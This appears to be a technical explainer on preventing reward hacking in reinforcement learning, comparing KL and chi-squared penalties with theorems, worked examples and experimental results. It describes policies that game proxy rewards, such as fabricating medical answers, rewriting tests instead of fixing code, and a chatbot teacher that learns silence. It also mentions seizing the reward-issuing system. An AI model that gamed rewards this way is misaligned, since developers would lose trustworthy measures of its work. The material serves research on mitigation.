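A KL penalty fails to stop a heavy-tailed exploit because the penalty uses a logarithm, and a style reward fails to stop jerky shortcuts because a policy can lose only a limited amount of that reward. A measure of closeness without these weaknesses might stop both. Laidlaw and colleagues propose the chi-squared divergence between occupancy measures and prove that limiting this divergence gives a lower bound on the true reward.

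### What correlation guarantees

Their guarantee depends on how strongly the proxy and true rewards correlate under the reference policy. To compare the two, subtract from each reward its average under the reference policy and divide by its standard deviation there:

$$Z = \frac{R - J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, R)}{\sigma_R}, \qquad \tilde{Z} = \frac{\tilde{R} - J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, \tilde{R})}{\sigma_{\tilde{R}}}.$$

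The correlation $r$ is the average of $Z\tilde{Z}$ over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. If $r$ is positive, the proxy is *r-correlated*. The true and proxy rewards can still differ greatly in states the reference policy rarely visits, such as one where a car is parked on the ramp.

Let $G$ be a policy's gain in true reward over the reference policy and $g$ its gain in proxy reward, each measured in these standard deviations. The theorem says that for any policy,

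$$G \;\ge\; \frac{g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}}{r},$$

where $\chi^2$ is the divergence of the policy's occupancy measure from the reference policy's. Hacking is therefore impossible while the right side is at least zero. Suppose $r = 0.8$ and training raises the proxy reward by one standard deviation. If the chi-squared divergence is 1, the true reward rises by at least $(1 - 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5$ standard deviations. If the divergence is 4, the bound is $(1 - 1.2)/0.8 = -0.25$. The policy may still be an improvement, but the theorem no longer rules out hacking.

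The proof is short. Consider $\tilde{Z} - rZ$, the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain. Under the reference policy its average is zero and its variance is $1 - 2r^2 + r^2 = 1 - r^2$. Under the new policy its average is

$$\sum_{s,a} \Big[\sqrt{\mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}}\,\big(\tilde{Z} - rZ\big)\Big]\left[\frac{\mu_\pi - \mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}}{\sqrt{\mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}}}\right].$$

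By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of products like this is at most the square root of the product of the two factors' sums of squares. The first factor's sum is the variance, $1 - r^2$, and the second's is the chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$. So the average of $\tilde{Z}$ can exceed $r$ times the average of $Z$ by at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}$, and rearranging gives the theorem.

The theorem requires that the new policy never visit a state-action pair that the reference policy never visits. It also requires both rewards to have finite variance under the reference policy, since otherwise their correlation doesn't exist.

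It also suggests optimizing the proxy reward minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, with $\lambda = \sigma_{\tilde{R}}\sqrt{1-r^2}$. A perfectly correlated proxy needs no penalty, and a proxy with $r = 0.8$ needs a weight of 0.6 standard deviations. With this objective, an exact optimizer can't end up with less true reward than the reference policy, because it could always stay at the reference.

However, the right weight depends on $r$, and $r$ depends on the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues show that if a reward model's average squared error on the reference policy's behavior is at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the true reward's variance, then $r$ is at least $1 - \varepsilon$. A developer could estimate this error by having experts grade a sample of the reference policy's answers, but rare exploits can ruin the estimate. In the medical example, where the reference model fabricates 1 percent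 of its answers, the correlation $r$ is 0.58. If experts grade 100 answers and none happens to be fabricated, the correlation looks perfect. The formula then sets the penalty to zero, and the trained model fabricates every answer.

### KL against chi-squared

The medical example also shows what the chi-squared divergence changes when $r$ isn't a problem. If training subtracts $\frac{\lambda}{2}\chi^2$ instead of a KL penalty, the best policy is

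$$\pi^*(x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\max\!\left(0,\; \frac{\tilde{R}(x) - c}{\lambda}\right),$$

where the constant $c$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The multiplier grows in a straight line with the proxy reward, not exponentially as under a KL penalty.

Brief, thorough and fabricated answers have proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and true rewards of 0, 1 and −1, respectively. The table compares two policies with the same average proxy reward. The chi-squared policy uses $\lambda \approx 0.163$.

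| | Brief | Thorough | Fabricated | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| KL penalty, $\beta = 0.5$ | 42.6% | 31.5% | 25.9% | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 29.3% | 58.1% | 12.6% | 0.83 | 0.45 |

Under the KL penalty, fabricated answers become 26 times as common and thorough ones only 3.5 times. Under the chi-squared penalty, fabricated answers become about 13 times as common and thorough ones about 6.5 times, so the same proxy reward comes mostly from thorough answers. With the best possible weight for each penalty, the true reward reaches 0.64 under chi-squared and 0.14 under KL.

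Even at that best weight, 18 percent of the chi-squared policy's answers are fabricated. If $\lambda$ is below about 0.025, the policy does worse than the reference model. The advantage also depends on the exploit being rarer than the honest improvement. An excellent answer that the reference model writes 1 percent of the time would be as hard to reach as a fabricated one.

The difference is much larger for heavy-tailed errors. In the earlier example with a tail of $t^{-3}$ and a threshold of 10,000, the policy moves only 0.02 nats in KL but about 1,000,000 in chi-squared. Its proxy reward rises by about 17 standard deviations, but with $r = 0.8$ the theorem's penalty for that chi-squared divergence is 600 standard deviations, which far outweighs the gain.

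Changing the policy can't change the average of any quantity by more than its standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. So if the proxy reward has finite variance, a chi-squared divergence of 0.01 limits the gain in its average to a tenth of a standard deviation, however heavy the tail is, and catastrophic Goodhart can't happen.

If the reward has infinite variance, a policy can gain a lot of average reward while its chi-squared divergence from the base policy stays small. Suppose the chance of a reward above $t$ is $t^{-1.5}$ under the base policy, and a new policy raises it to $10/t$. This increases the average reward by about 30 for any large $t$, but the chi-squared divergence is about 1 for $t = 10{,}000$ and only 0.01 for $t = 100$ million. So the chi-squared penalty fails in the same way as the KL penalty, but only for rewards with heavier tails.

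Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) also favored chi-squared in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, which studies training directly on a fixed set of human preferences. Direct preference optimization treats $\beta$ times the logarithm of an answer's probability ratio as that answer's reward. Their method, chi-squared preference optimization, adds the ratio itself to the logarithm. Making an answer 100 times as likely as under the reference model then implies a reward of about $104.6\,\beta$ instead of $4.6\,\beta$, so the preferences have to favor the answer far more strongly to produce that increase. They prove that the resulting model does nearly as well as any policy that the preference data cover well, a guarantee that KL regularization doesn't give. Laidlaw and colleagues describe that work as primarily theoretical. Laidlaw's theorem covers any correlated proxy, including hand-written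 ones.

### Actions against states

The theorem compares occupancy measures because, as in the insulin example, similar actions can lead to very different states. Laidlaw and colleagues also consider penalties that increase with the average difference in actions, measured by KL, chi-squared or any other divergence of the same family. They prove that for every such penalty, there is an environment with an r-correlated proxy in which some policy improves the penalized objective but earns less true reward than the reference policy.

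Their proof uses an environment with four states, which we can picture as a clinic. Under the reference policy, the proxy and true rewards agree 90 percent of the time. The clinic spends the other 10 percent on patients with one chronic disease, half of it on patients who receive treatment and half on patients who no longer do. Treated patients are healthy but expensive, so their true reward is 1 and their proxy reward is −1. Untreated patients have the opposite rewards. The correlation between the two rewards is therefore 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

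At each step, the reference policy has a 1 percent chance of ending a patient's treatment, which never resumes. A new policy has a 2 percent chance of ending it. Every action looks almost normal, and the KL divergence between the two policies' actions averages 0.00013 nats per step. But the share of time spent on untreated patients rises from 5 to 6.7 percent, which raises the proxy reward by 0.033 and lowers the true reward by the same amount.

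A large enough penalty weight, about 250 here, would outweigh the reward gained from this change. But if the steps were a tenth as long and the discount factor were adjusted to match, the probabilities would be 0.1 and 0.2 percent. The harm would be the same, but the average divergence would be about a tenth as large, and the weight would have to be about 2,600. So no fixed weight works in every environment. A penalty on occupancy doesn't have this problem, because the share of untreated patients changes by the same amount in both cases.

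The loophole comes from averaging the penalty over steps. If we instead sum the penalty over the whole run, discounting later steps, the total is about 0.013 nats in both versions of the clinic. This discounted total is never smaller than the KL divergence between the two occupancy measures.

That matters for language models because the standard KL penalty adds up over tokens. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that when a model writes a single answer, the total equals the KL divergence between occupancy measures, since only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. The choice between actions and occupancy therefore makes no difference in ordinary chatbot training. They expect the two to differ when models learn from long conversations or use tools. But if the state is the full transcript, random replies from a user or tool don't break the equality, because their probabilities are the same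 under both policies and cancel in the ratio. The equality can fail if the state is something like the contents of a database, which many transcripts could produce. Even then, the summed penalty is at least as large as the occupancy divergence.

### Five experiments

Nobody can calculate a policy's occupancy measure directly in a complicated environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a discriminator to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the reference policy's. An ideally trained discriminator outputs the logarithm of the ratio between the two occupancy measures, and exponentiating that output gives the ratio used in the chi-squared penalty. This method resembles a style reward, but in theory the penalty has no upper limit.

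In practice, the researchers limited the penalty at each step because the exponential sometimes grew large enough to cause numerical errors. Training crashed when they removed the limit, but making the limit ten times larger or smaller had little effect on the results.

The method was tested in five environments, including the highway and insulin simulations. In the third, a policy sets the level of lockdown in a pandemic, and the proxy reward ignores the political damage. The fourth trains a language model with 1.4 billion parameters on scores from a tiny reward model, with a much larger reward model standing in for the true reward. In the fifth, a robot waters tomatoes in a small grid. If it stands in a sprinkler, all the tomatoes appear to be watered, which earns a high proxy reward but no true reward.

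The table gives the median true reward from five training runs, with the best penalty weight for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| | No penalty | KL between actions | Chi-squared between occupancies | Reference policy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −2.28 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −12.26 | −2.65 |
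| Insulin | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −72.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | 16.37 | not tested |
| Tomatoes | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 5.86 | 8.54 |

Every policy hacked its proxy when trained without a penalty, but every policy beat its reference policy when the penalty was the chi-squared divergence between their occupancies. In the traffic and insulin tasks, the policies trained with this penalty achieved about 85 percent of the improvement that training on the true reward would have given. In the pandemic task they achieved only 11 percent, so avoiding hacking there meant giving up most of the possible improvement.

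The last comparison changes both the divergence and what it compares. For insulin, nearly all the benefit came from comparing occupancies. KL between occupancies scored −48.9, almost as good as chi-squared, while chi-squared between actions scored −74.8, slightly worse than the reference. For the tomato robot, both changes were necessary, since KL between occupancies reached only 6.86. In the pandemic task, the best result, −10.24, came from KL between the distributions of states alone. So the experiments support comparing occupancies more consistently than they support chi-squared.

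The difference in the table is small for the language model, where only the divergence matters, but chi-squared was more reliable. Across five runs, a language model judge chose the chi-squared models' answers over the reference's between 52.0 and 54.0 percent of the time. For the KL models, the range was 11.9 to 53.8 percent because one run resulted in reward hacking. Chi-squared also beat the reference at five of the nine penalty weights, compared with two of nine for KL.

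For all of these figures, the researchers chose the best weight for each method by looking at the true reward, which a developer can't do. The choice matters a lot. In the traffic task, the best occupancy weight gave −1.15, and a weight a quarter as large gave −54.35.

A developer who doesn't know $r$ could set $\lambda$ to the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference policy. This is the most cautious value the theorem ever recommends, and nobody needs the true reward to calculate it. The researchers' full results include this weight:

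| | Chi-squared with the cautious weight | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1.85 | −2.28 |
| Pandemic | −12.20 | −12.26 |
| Insulin | −113.3 | −72.6 |
| Language model | 16.13 | 16.37 |
| Tomatoes | 7.99 | 5.86 |

The policy beat the reference in three environments, one of them barely, and fell below it in two. An exact optimizer of the theorem's objective would never fall below the reference at this weight, so the insulin result must come from approximations in training, such as an inaccurate discriminator. The guarantee therefore depends on how accurately the divergence is estimated. The theorem's weight doesn't strictly apply to the language model, because its training penalized the divergence itself instead of its square root.

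### Preparing for the worst true reward

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) use the same definition for a different problem, in which the developer knows the proxy and $r$ but nothing else about the true reward. Many true rewards are consistent with this information, and a given policy can do much worse under some of them than under others. They train the policy to do as well as possible under whichever of these rewards is worst for it.

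They solve for the worst case exactly. If $g$ is the gain in proxy reward, and we measure both rewards in standard deviations, the gain in true reward is at least

$$r\,g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}.$$

This bound is better than the one in the earlier theorem. With $r = 0.8$, $g = 1$ and a chi-squared divergence of 1, it guarantees a gain of 0.8 instead of 0.5. With a divergence of 4, it gives −0.24 instead of −0.25. But both bounds are zero when $g = \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}$, so they rule out hacking for exactly the same policies. The new bound improves how much gain is guaranteed and which policy scores best when training maximizes the bound.

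A second version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as commute time and acceleration. This excludes many implausible true rewards. The developer can also see which weights would give the policy the lowest true reward, and therefore which part of the proxy to fix first.

In the experiments, both versions had better worst-case returns than the method of Laidlaw and colleagues and remained competitive on the true reward. The version with known features lost some of its advantage when the true reward contained a feature that training had left out. The experiments also showed that the original method trained its discriminator too little, so its policies still visited states the reference policy never reached. More discriminator training reduced these visits and improved the worst-case return, even without the new objective.

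Liu and colleagues take the correlation $r$ as given and say that no principled way to choose it exists. Guessing too high is unsafe, but guessing too low is safe because a guarantee calculated for $r = 0.5$ still holds if the correlation is really 0.8, provided the proxy reward has risen. They tried several values and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case return. Unlike the earlier experiments, this method doesn't use the true reward, but each value of $r$ allows a different set of true rewards, so the worst cases aren't directly comparable. They acknowledge that it's unclear which worst case is meaningful when $r$ is unknown.

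They set $r = 0.3$ for the traffic task. The weight that worked best for Laidlaw and colleagues in the same task corresponds to $r = 0.98$. These values are too far apart for both to be estimates of the real correlation, so in practice $r$ is a setting that developers tune.

### Search around a cloned policy

In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) tested these ideas on simulated robots that plan. The robots start from a *cloned policy*, which imitates recorded behavior and serves as the reference. At each step, the planner takes the next 20 actions the cloned policy would choose and makes 256 noisy copies of this plan. It simulates each copy and scores it with a reward model trained on preferences. It then takes a weighted average of the copies and executes only the first action before planning again.

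The standard weights are proportional to $e^{\text{score}/\lambda}$, so this is the exponential tilt again, with the 256 copies as the reference distribution. A small $\lambda$ makes the search optimize the score more strongly, because the highest-scoring plan gets almost all the weight. The planner uses the true physics, so the researchers could replace the reward model with the true reward and see how much of any loss came from the reward model.

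The experiments used two simulated walkers, the cheetah and the hopper, and a robot arm that opens a drawer or slides a plate. For one set of drawer experiments, one of the researchers watched 300 pairs of clips without knowing their true rewards and chose the better clip in each pair or answered "can't tell". The table shows the average true reward and, for the arm, the number of successful runs in parentheses.

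| | Cheetah | Hopper | Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate, 500 synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy | 412 | 502 | 898 (10/10) | 898 (10/10) | 1,111 (10/10) |
| Equal weights, no search | 233 | 418 | 852 (10/10) | 852 (10/10) | 1,051 (10/10) |
| Hard search, true reward | 980 | 396 | 1,090 (10/10) | 1,090 (10/10) | 1,139 (10/10) |
| Hard search, reward model | 262 | 356 | 504 (11/20) | 216 (0/20) | 436 (15/20) |
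| Calibrated rule | 357 | 539 | 840 (50/50) | 852 (50/50) | 959 (50/50) |

With human labels, hard search never opened the drawer in 20 runs, although the cloned policy opened it every time. The arm pulled at the air about 10 centimeters in front of the handle. But on the window-opening task, search improved the true reward with every number of labels. On the hopper, even search with the true reward did worse than the cloned policy, because a 20-step plan ends before the hopper falls.

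When the researcher preferred one clip, that choice matched the true reward 97.6 percent of the time, and the reward model predicted 97 percent of the labels it hadn't seen in training. The problem seems to come from the 55 pairs that were too close to call. When the researchers labeled all 300 pairs by true reward, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. When they left out the 55 close pairs and labeled the rest by true reward, it never opened the drawer. The planner chooses among 256 very similar plans, so it needs a reward model that can rank close alternatives.

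Bakshi and Bose prove a bound for this kind of search with the same Cauchy–Schwarz step. Let $\sigma_e$ be the standard deviation of the reward model's error across the 256 plans. The gain that the reward model predicts and the true gain can differ by at most

$$\sigma_e \sqrt{\chi^2},$$

where the chi-squared divergence compares the planner's weights with equal weights. The bound is tight, meaning that some error with this standard deviation produces exactly this difference. An error that affects all the plans equally does no harm, because it doesn't change their ranking.

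Suppose the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.6. Putting equal weight on the better half of the plans gives $\sqrt{\chi^2} = 1$ and raises the average score by about 0.8, so the true gain is at least about 0.8 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2. Choosing only the best of the 256 plans gives $\sqrt{\chi^2} \approx 16$. Even if that plan scores 3 points above the average, the true gain is only guaranteed to be at least about 3 − 0.6 × 16 = −6.6. Adding more plans lowers this bound further, because the highest score grows very slowly while $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ grows with the square root of the number of plans.

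The best guarantee comes from chi-squared weights, which rise linearly with the score, and a $\lambda$ for which $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2} = \sigma_e$. The planner can check this condition from its own weights. But if the errors vary as much as the scores do, no choice of weights guarantees any gain, and the planner should not search. When the true reward is rescaled to fit the scores as well as possible, the errors vary this much exactly when the reward model's scores don't correlate positively with the true reward across the plans.

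This correlation plays the same role as $r$, but it is measured across the plans the robot is choosing between at that moment. Accuracy on held-out labels was a poor predictor of it. The drawer's reward model with 500 labels predicted 88 percent of held-out labels correctly, yet its correlation with the true reward across the planner's options was only 0.07. For the hopper, the correlation was 0.08 on the labeled data and 0.66 across the planner's options.

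The choice of divergence mattered less here than in the medical example. With $\lambda = 0.01$, chi-squared weights did about as badly as exponential ones on the arm, scoring 480 against 504 with synthetic drawer labels and 211 against 216 with human ones. At an equal distance from the starting plans, both gave similar true rewards, so the researchers conclude that chi-squared weights help mainly by staying closer to those plans. One likely reason the choice mattered less is that all 256 plans start with the same probability, so there are no extremely rare plans for the chi-squared divergence to penalize.

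Bakshi and Bose's rule requires an estimate of $\sigma_e$. To get one, they rank 100 pairs of the planner's options and count how often the reward model agrees. If it agrees on a share $c$ of the pairs and the rewards are roughly normal, the correlation is $\sin(\pi(c - \tfrac{1}{2}))$. Agreement on 75 percent of pairs gives a correlation of 0.71, and agreement on half gives zero, in which case the planner doesn't search.

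This calibrated rule was the safest method tested. With synthetic labels, the arm succeeded in every run on both the drawer and the plate and kept 86 to 94 percent of the cloned policy's true reward. With human labels, the rule correctly resulted in no search. But it never beat the cloned policy on these tasks, so running that policy alone would have been better. Some of the loss comes from averaging noisy copies, which lowers the reward even without search. The rule did beat the cloned policy on the hopper.

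The guarantee covers only the choice among plans at a single state, not any loss caused by the noise or what happens beyond the planner's 20-step horizon. The same calibration is also used for all states, although the reward model may be less accurate in some of them. The experiments are small and use simple reward models, simulated robots, and human labels from only two people.

Another weakness is how the 100 pairs were ranked. In the main results the researchers ranked them by true reward, which a real developer couldn't do. When the researcher who had labeled the training clips ranked the pairs by eye, the arm opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs, compared with all 10 using the other researcher's rankings. Random ranking mistakes make the rule more cautious, but if the person and the reward model share a bias, it inflates their agreement and the rule searches too hard. Both people also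 called about 70 percent of the pairs ties, leaving the easier pairs, on which agreement is higher. After a correction for this, the arm opened the drawer in all 10 runs with the first researcher's rankings too.

Labeling clips of the planner's own behavior helped more than any change to the search. When the researchers spent half of their 500 synthetic drawer labels on these clips, hard search scored 834 instead of 504. When they also trained five reward models and subtracted a penalty wherever the models disagreed, it scored 975, above the cloned policy's 898, and opened the drawer every time.

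## What if the reference behavior already allows the exploit?

Even a better measure of closeness only keeps a policy close to its reference. If the reference occasionally uses the exploit, a policy can stay close to it and use the exploit much more often. Suppose a company trains a coding model from a reference that, once in 1,000 tasks, rewrites the tests instead of fixing the program. A limit on KL divergence determines how often the trained model can do the same.

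### What a limit on KL divergence guarantees

Divide everything the model might do into exploits and everything else. Let $p_0$ be the total probability of exploits under the reference and $p$ their probability under the new policy. Merging outcomes into groups never increases the KL divergence, so

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \;\ge\; p \log\frac{p}{p_0} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}.$$

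A policy can reach this bound by multiplying the probability of every exploit by one factor and the probability of everything else by another.

If the reference policy uses the exploit in 0.1 percent of tasks ($p_0 = 0.001$), a KL limit of 1 nat allows the trained policy to use it in about 22 percent, because $0.22 \log(0.22/0.001) + 0.78 \log(0.78/0.999) \approx 1.19 - 0.19 = 1$. A policy that always uses the exploit has a divergence of $\log 1{,}000$, or about 6.9 nats.

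| Limit on KL divergence | Highest exploit rate if the reference rate is 1 in 1,000 | Highest exploit rate if the reference rate is 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 0.8% | 0.16% |
| 0.1 nats | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| 1 nat | 22% | 9.5% |
| Needed for 100% | 6.9 nats | 13.8 nats |

A rare exploit therefore stays rare only if the limit is tight. Under a limit of 1 nat, making the exploit a thousand times rarer in the reference lowers the highest possible rate only from 22 to 9.5 percent. But if the exploit has zero probability under the reference, any policy that uses it has infinite divergence, so no finite limit allows it.

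Some measures of closeness lack this property. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, compare KL divergence with *total variation distance*, which for two groups is the difference between $p$ and $p_0$. A limit of 0.1 on this distance lets a policy use an exploit up to 10 percent of the time even if the reference never does. They prove that under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely than under the reference are those that maximize the proxy reward, even if the reference is perfectly trustworthy.

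The chi-squared divergence rules out any behavior that has zero probability under the reference model. But a language model gives every token at least a tiny probability, so no text is ruled out completely. In practice, the protection depends on how small the exploit's probability is.

### When two outputs are equally likely under the reference

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty also shows how that policy chooses between two particular outputs. If we divide its probability for output $a$ by its probability for output $b$, the constant $Z$ cancels:

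$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = e^{(\tilde{R}(a) - \tilde{R}(b))/\beta} \cdot \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}.$$

If the two outputs are equally likely under the reference, the last factor is 1 and the proxy alone determines which becomes more likely. For example, an image model might be equally likely to produce a sharp photograph of a shop sign or a noisy one with slightly crisper letters. If the proxy measures only legibility and gives the noisy image 0.1 points more, then with $\beta = 0.05$ that image becomes 7.4 times as likely as the sharp one. The penalty does nothing to prevent this, even if people would prefer the sharp image.

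The last factor can also limit good outputs, since an excellent image that is rare under the reference stays rare after training, as do rare lines of reasoning.

He, Ye and colleagues (2025) conclude in *GARDO* that a penalty helps only on outputs whose proxy reward is misleading and slows learning on all the others. They train image generators and apply the KL penalty to roughly the most suspicious 10 percent of images. An image's suspicion score is the share of other images in the batch that it beats on the proxy, minus the average share it beats according to two other reward models. For example, an image that beats 95 percent of the batch on the proxy but only 30 and 40 percent on the other two scores 0.60.

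The method also resets the reference whenever the policy drifts too far from it or after a fixed number of steps, and gives more weight to good images that differ from the others made for the same prompt.

He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on two proxies. One was how accurately software could read the requested words in the image. The other was GenEval, an automatic check of whether an image contains the right objects in the right numbers, colors and positions. They measured quality with several other models, including HPSv3, a human-preference reward model that they did not use in training.

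| | Text accuracy | HPSv3 after text training | GenEval score | HPSv3 after GenEval training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| No penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 0.94 | 6.91 |
| KL penalty on every image | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| GARDO without the diversity weighting | 0.91 | 9.22 | 0.95 | 8.61 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

GARDO matched the unpenalized runs on the proxy and lost far less quality. But after GenEval training, its HPSv3 score was still below the starting model's, which would count as mild hacking if HPSv3 were the true reward. The ordinary penalty improved both scores in the same number of steps, although its proxy score rose less than GARDO's. Much of GARDO's quality advantage came from the diversity weighting rather than the selective penalty.

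An ordinary KL penalty can limit how much a model improves. In a counting test, the researchers trained models to draw one to nine objects and then asked for ten, which the starting model managed 1 percent of the time. The rate rose to 9 percent with a strong KL penalty on every image, 28 percent with no penalty, and 38 percent with GARDO.

Most of GARDO's protection comes from the two extra reward models, not from the reference. An image that all three models overrate escapes the penalty. The resets add another risk, because any exploit the policy has already learned becomes part of the next reference. He and colleagues also report good results on the two extra models' scores, but this is weaker evidence because those scores helped determine which images were penalized.

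### A reference learned by imitation

Developers seldom have a trusted policy whose probabilities they can compute, so they train a model to imitate people, using text or recordings those people made. Cohen and colleagues call the person being imitated the *demonstrator*, and ask whether a policy that stays close to the imitating model also stays close to the demonstrator.

A policy can stay close to an imitator that is itself close to the demonstrator and still end up far from the demonstrator. Ordinary distances rule this out, since two houses that are each within a kilometer of a church are within two kilometers of each other. This rule is the *triangle inequality*, and KL divergence doesn't obey it. Suppose the demonstrator never rewrites tests and the imitator does so once in 1,000 tasks. The demonstrator's KL divergence from the imitator is −log 0.999, or 0.001 nats, so the imitation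 is nearly perfect by this measure. A policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the demonstrator. If the company then allows 1 nat of divergence from the imitator, the policy can rewrite the tests in 22 percent of tasks.

Imitation training and the KL penalty in reinforcement learning measure divergence in opposite directions. Imitation training minimizes an average over what the demonstrator does, so it hardly penalizes an imitator for giving a little probability to things the demonstrator never does. The KL penalty averages over what the new policy does, and the new policy can concentrate on those things.

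More careful imitation doesn't remove this leftover probability, because a well-calibrated imitator has to remain uncertain about what the demonstrator would do in situations the recordings don't cover. Cohen and colleagues study an idealized imitator, *Solomonoff induction*, which considers every hypothesis about the demonstrator that a computer program can express. A hypothesis whose program is $\ell$ bits long starts with a weight proportional to $2^{-\ell}$, so simpler hypotheses count for more. The imitator updates these weights by Bayes' rule and predicts with the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions.

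### Why a new situation weakens the limit

Their main theorem concerns the first time that some event $E$ happens, such as the first task in a new programming language. From that moment on, there is a policy that earns nearly the highest possible proxy reward and whose KL divergence from the imitator, over the whole rest of the run, is at most $\Delta \ln 2$ nats, where

$$\Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(u) + d.$$

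$K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something. $U$ is the proxy reward for a whole run, $E$ is the event, $u$ is a number that encodes how much reward to aim for, and $d$ is a constant that covers the planning code.

The proof pairs each hypothesis about the demonstrator with a second version that predicts the same behavior until $E$ happens and pursuit of the proxy reward afterward. The second version's program needs at most $\Delta$ extra bits, so its starting weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times that of the original. The two versions make the same predictions before $E$, so earlier data cannot change their relative weights. When $E$ happens, hypotheses that predict pursuit of the proxy therefore hold at least a share $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight. The imitator then gives every later sequence of actions at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that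 the reward-seeking policy gives it. The logarithm of the reward-seeking policy's probability divided by the imitator's is therefore at most $\Delta \ln 2$, which bounds the KL divergence.

The bound on divergence doesn't grow with the length of the run. If $\Delta$ is 1,000 bits, the policy's total divergence is at most 693 nats, which averages less than 0.001 nats per action over a million actions. A policy can also copy the imitator without adding any divergence until something new happens, and only then start pursuing the proxy.

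This argument holds however well the demonstrator behaves, because the imitator assigns the probability out of ignorance. The result is alarming only if nearly maximal proxy reward requires unacceptable behavior, such as taking control of the system that issues the reward. Like the theorem about heavy tails, the argument shows that a policy exists but does not show that training will find it.

The amount of imitation data does not appear in the bound. More data helps only because more of the simple events have already occurred, so the events that would still be new take longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses the event "it is now step $T$", which is always new when it happens. Some enormous values of $T$, such as $10^{100}$, have very short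 descriptions, so there is always a simple event that has not yet happened.

That event may be so far off, at step $10^{100}$ for example, that a system running for a year would never reach it. The practical worry is more about ordinary new situations. Cohen and colleagues point out that developers of self-driving cars still encounter road conditions that are missing from their enormous datasets.

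### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Solomonoff induction can't be computed exactly, so the researchers tested parts of the argument with Mixtral 8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. Mixtral played a student in a conversation and also served as the reference for a second policy, which played the teacher. A small model rated the sentiment of each student reply from 0 to 1, and the teacher received this rating as its reward. The conversation ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

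The researchers first tried the usual per-token penalty but couldn't find a good weight for it. Once the teacher discovered a rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and when the weight was large enough to prevent this, the teacher never learned anything. They therefore built a policy that cannot exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation, and trained teachers with budgets of 10 and 20 nats.

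The teachers increasingly stayed silent. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5 points, and silent exchanges use very few tokens. Thirty silent exchanges would earn 15 points, while five long, delighted replies could earn at most 5. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher stopped speaking almost completely and switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more exchanges. With 10 nats, it used most of its budget on the same strategy but couldn't sustain it as well.

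GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against the 20-nat teacher | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
| Mixtral against the 10-nat teacher | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| 10-nat teacher against the 20-nat teacher | 10-nat teacher, 82.3% | 10-nat teacher, 85.7% |

Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in Mixtral's training data had a teacher who kept answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. Since $e^{10}$ is about 22,000, they guess that the 10-nat teacher is within 10 nats of Mixtral but more than 10 nats from real conversations. Their guess is plausible but hard to check, because web text also includes blank forms and broken transcripts.

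The experiment supports the theory's claim that reinforcement learning can exploit an imitator's tendency to continue a simple pattern. It doesn't confirm that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple *because* they maximize reward, since silence is simple for other reasons. It also doesn't test the theorem itself, because Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian imitator and the researchers say both the model and the training were too weak. The judge was a weak model by current standards, though few people would prefer the silent teacher.

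The teacher's strategy has a low total divergence because most of the divergence comes at the start. Suppose a reference leaves its first reply empty in one of 1,000 conversations. If the first reply was empty, it leaves the second empty one time in ten, and if both were empty, it leaves each later reply empty 99 percent of the time. A policy that leaves every reply empty has a divergence of 6.9 nats for the first reply, 2.3 for the second and 0.01 for each one after that. A hundred more empty replies add only 1 nat, for a total of 10.2, because the reference itself would usually continue the pattern once it had started.

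Cohen and colleagues advise developers to look at total KL divergence rather than the average per token. When they doubled the length of the conversation but kept the total KL budget the same, the allowed divergence per token halved. Yet empty replies remained about as common with a budget of 10 nats and became more common with 20. The average per token would have made the longer conversations look closer to the reference.

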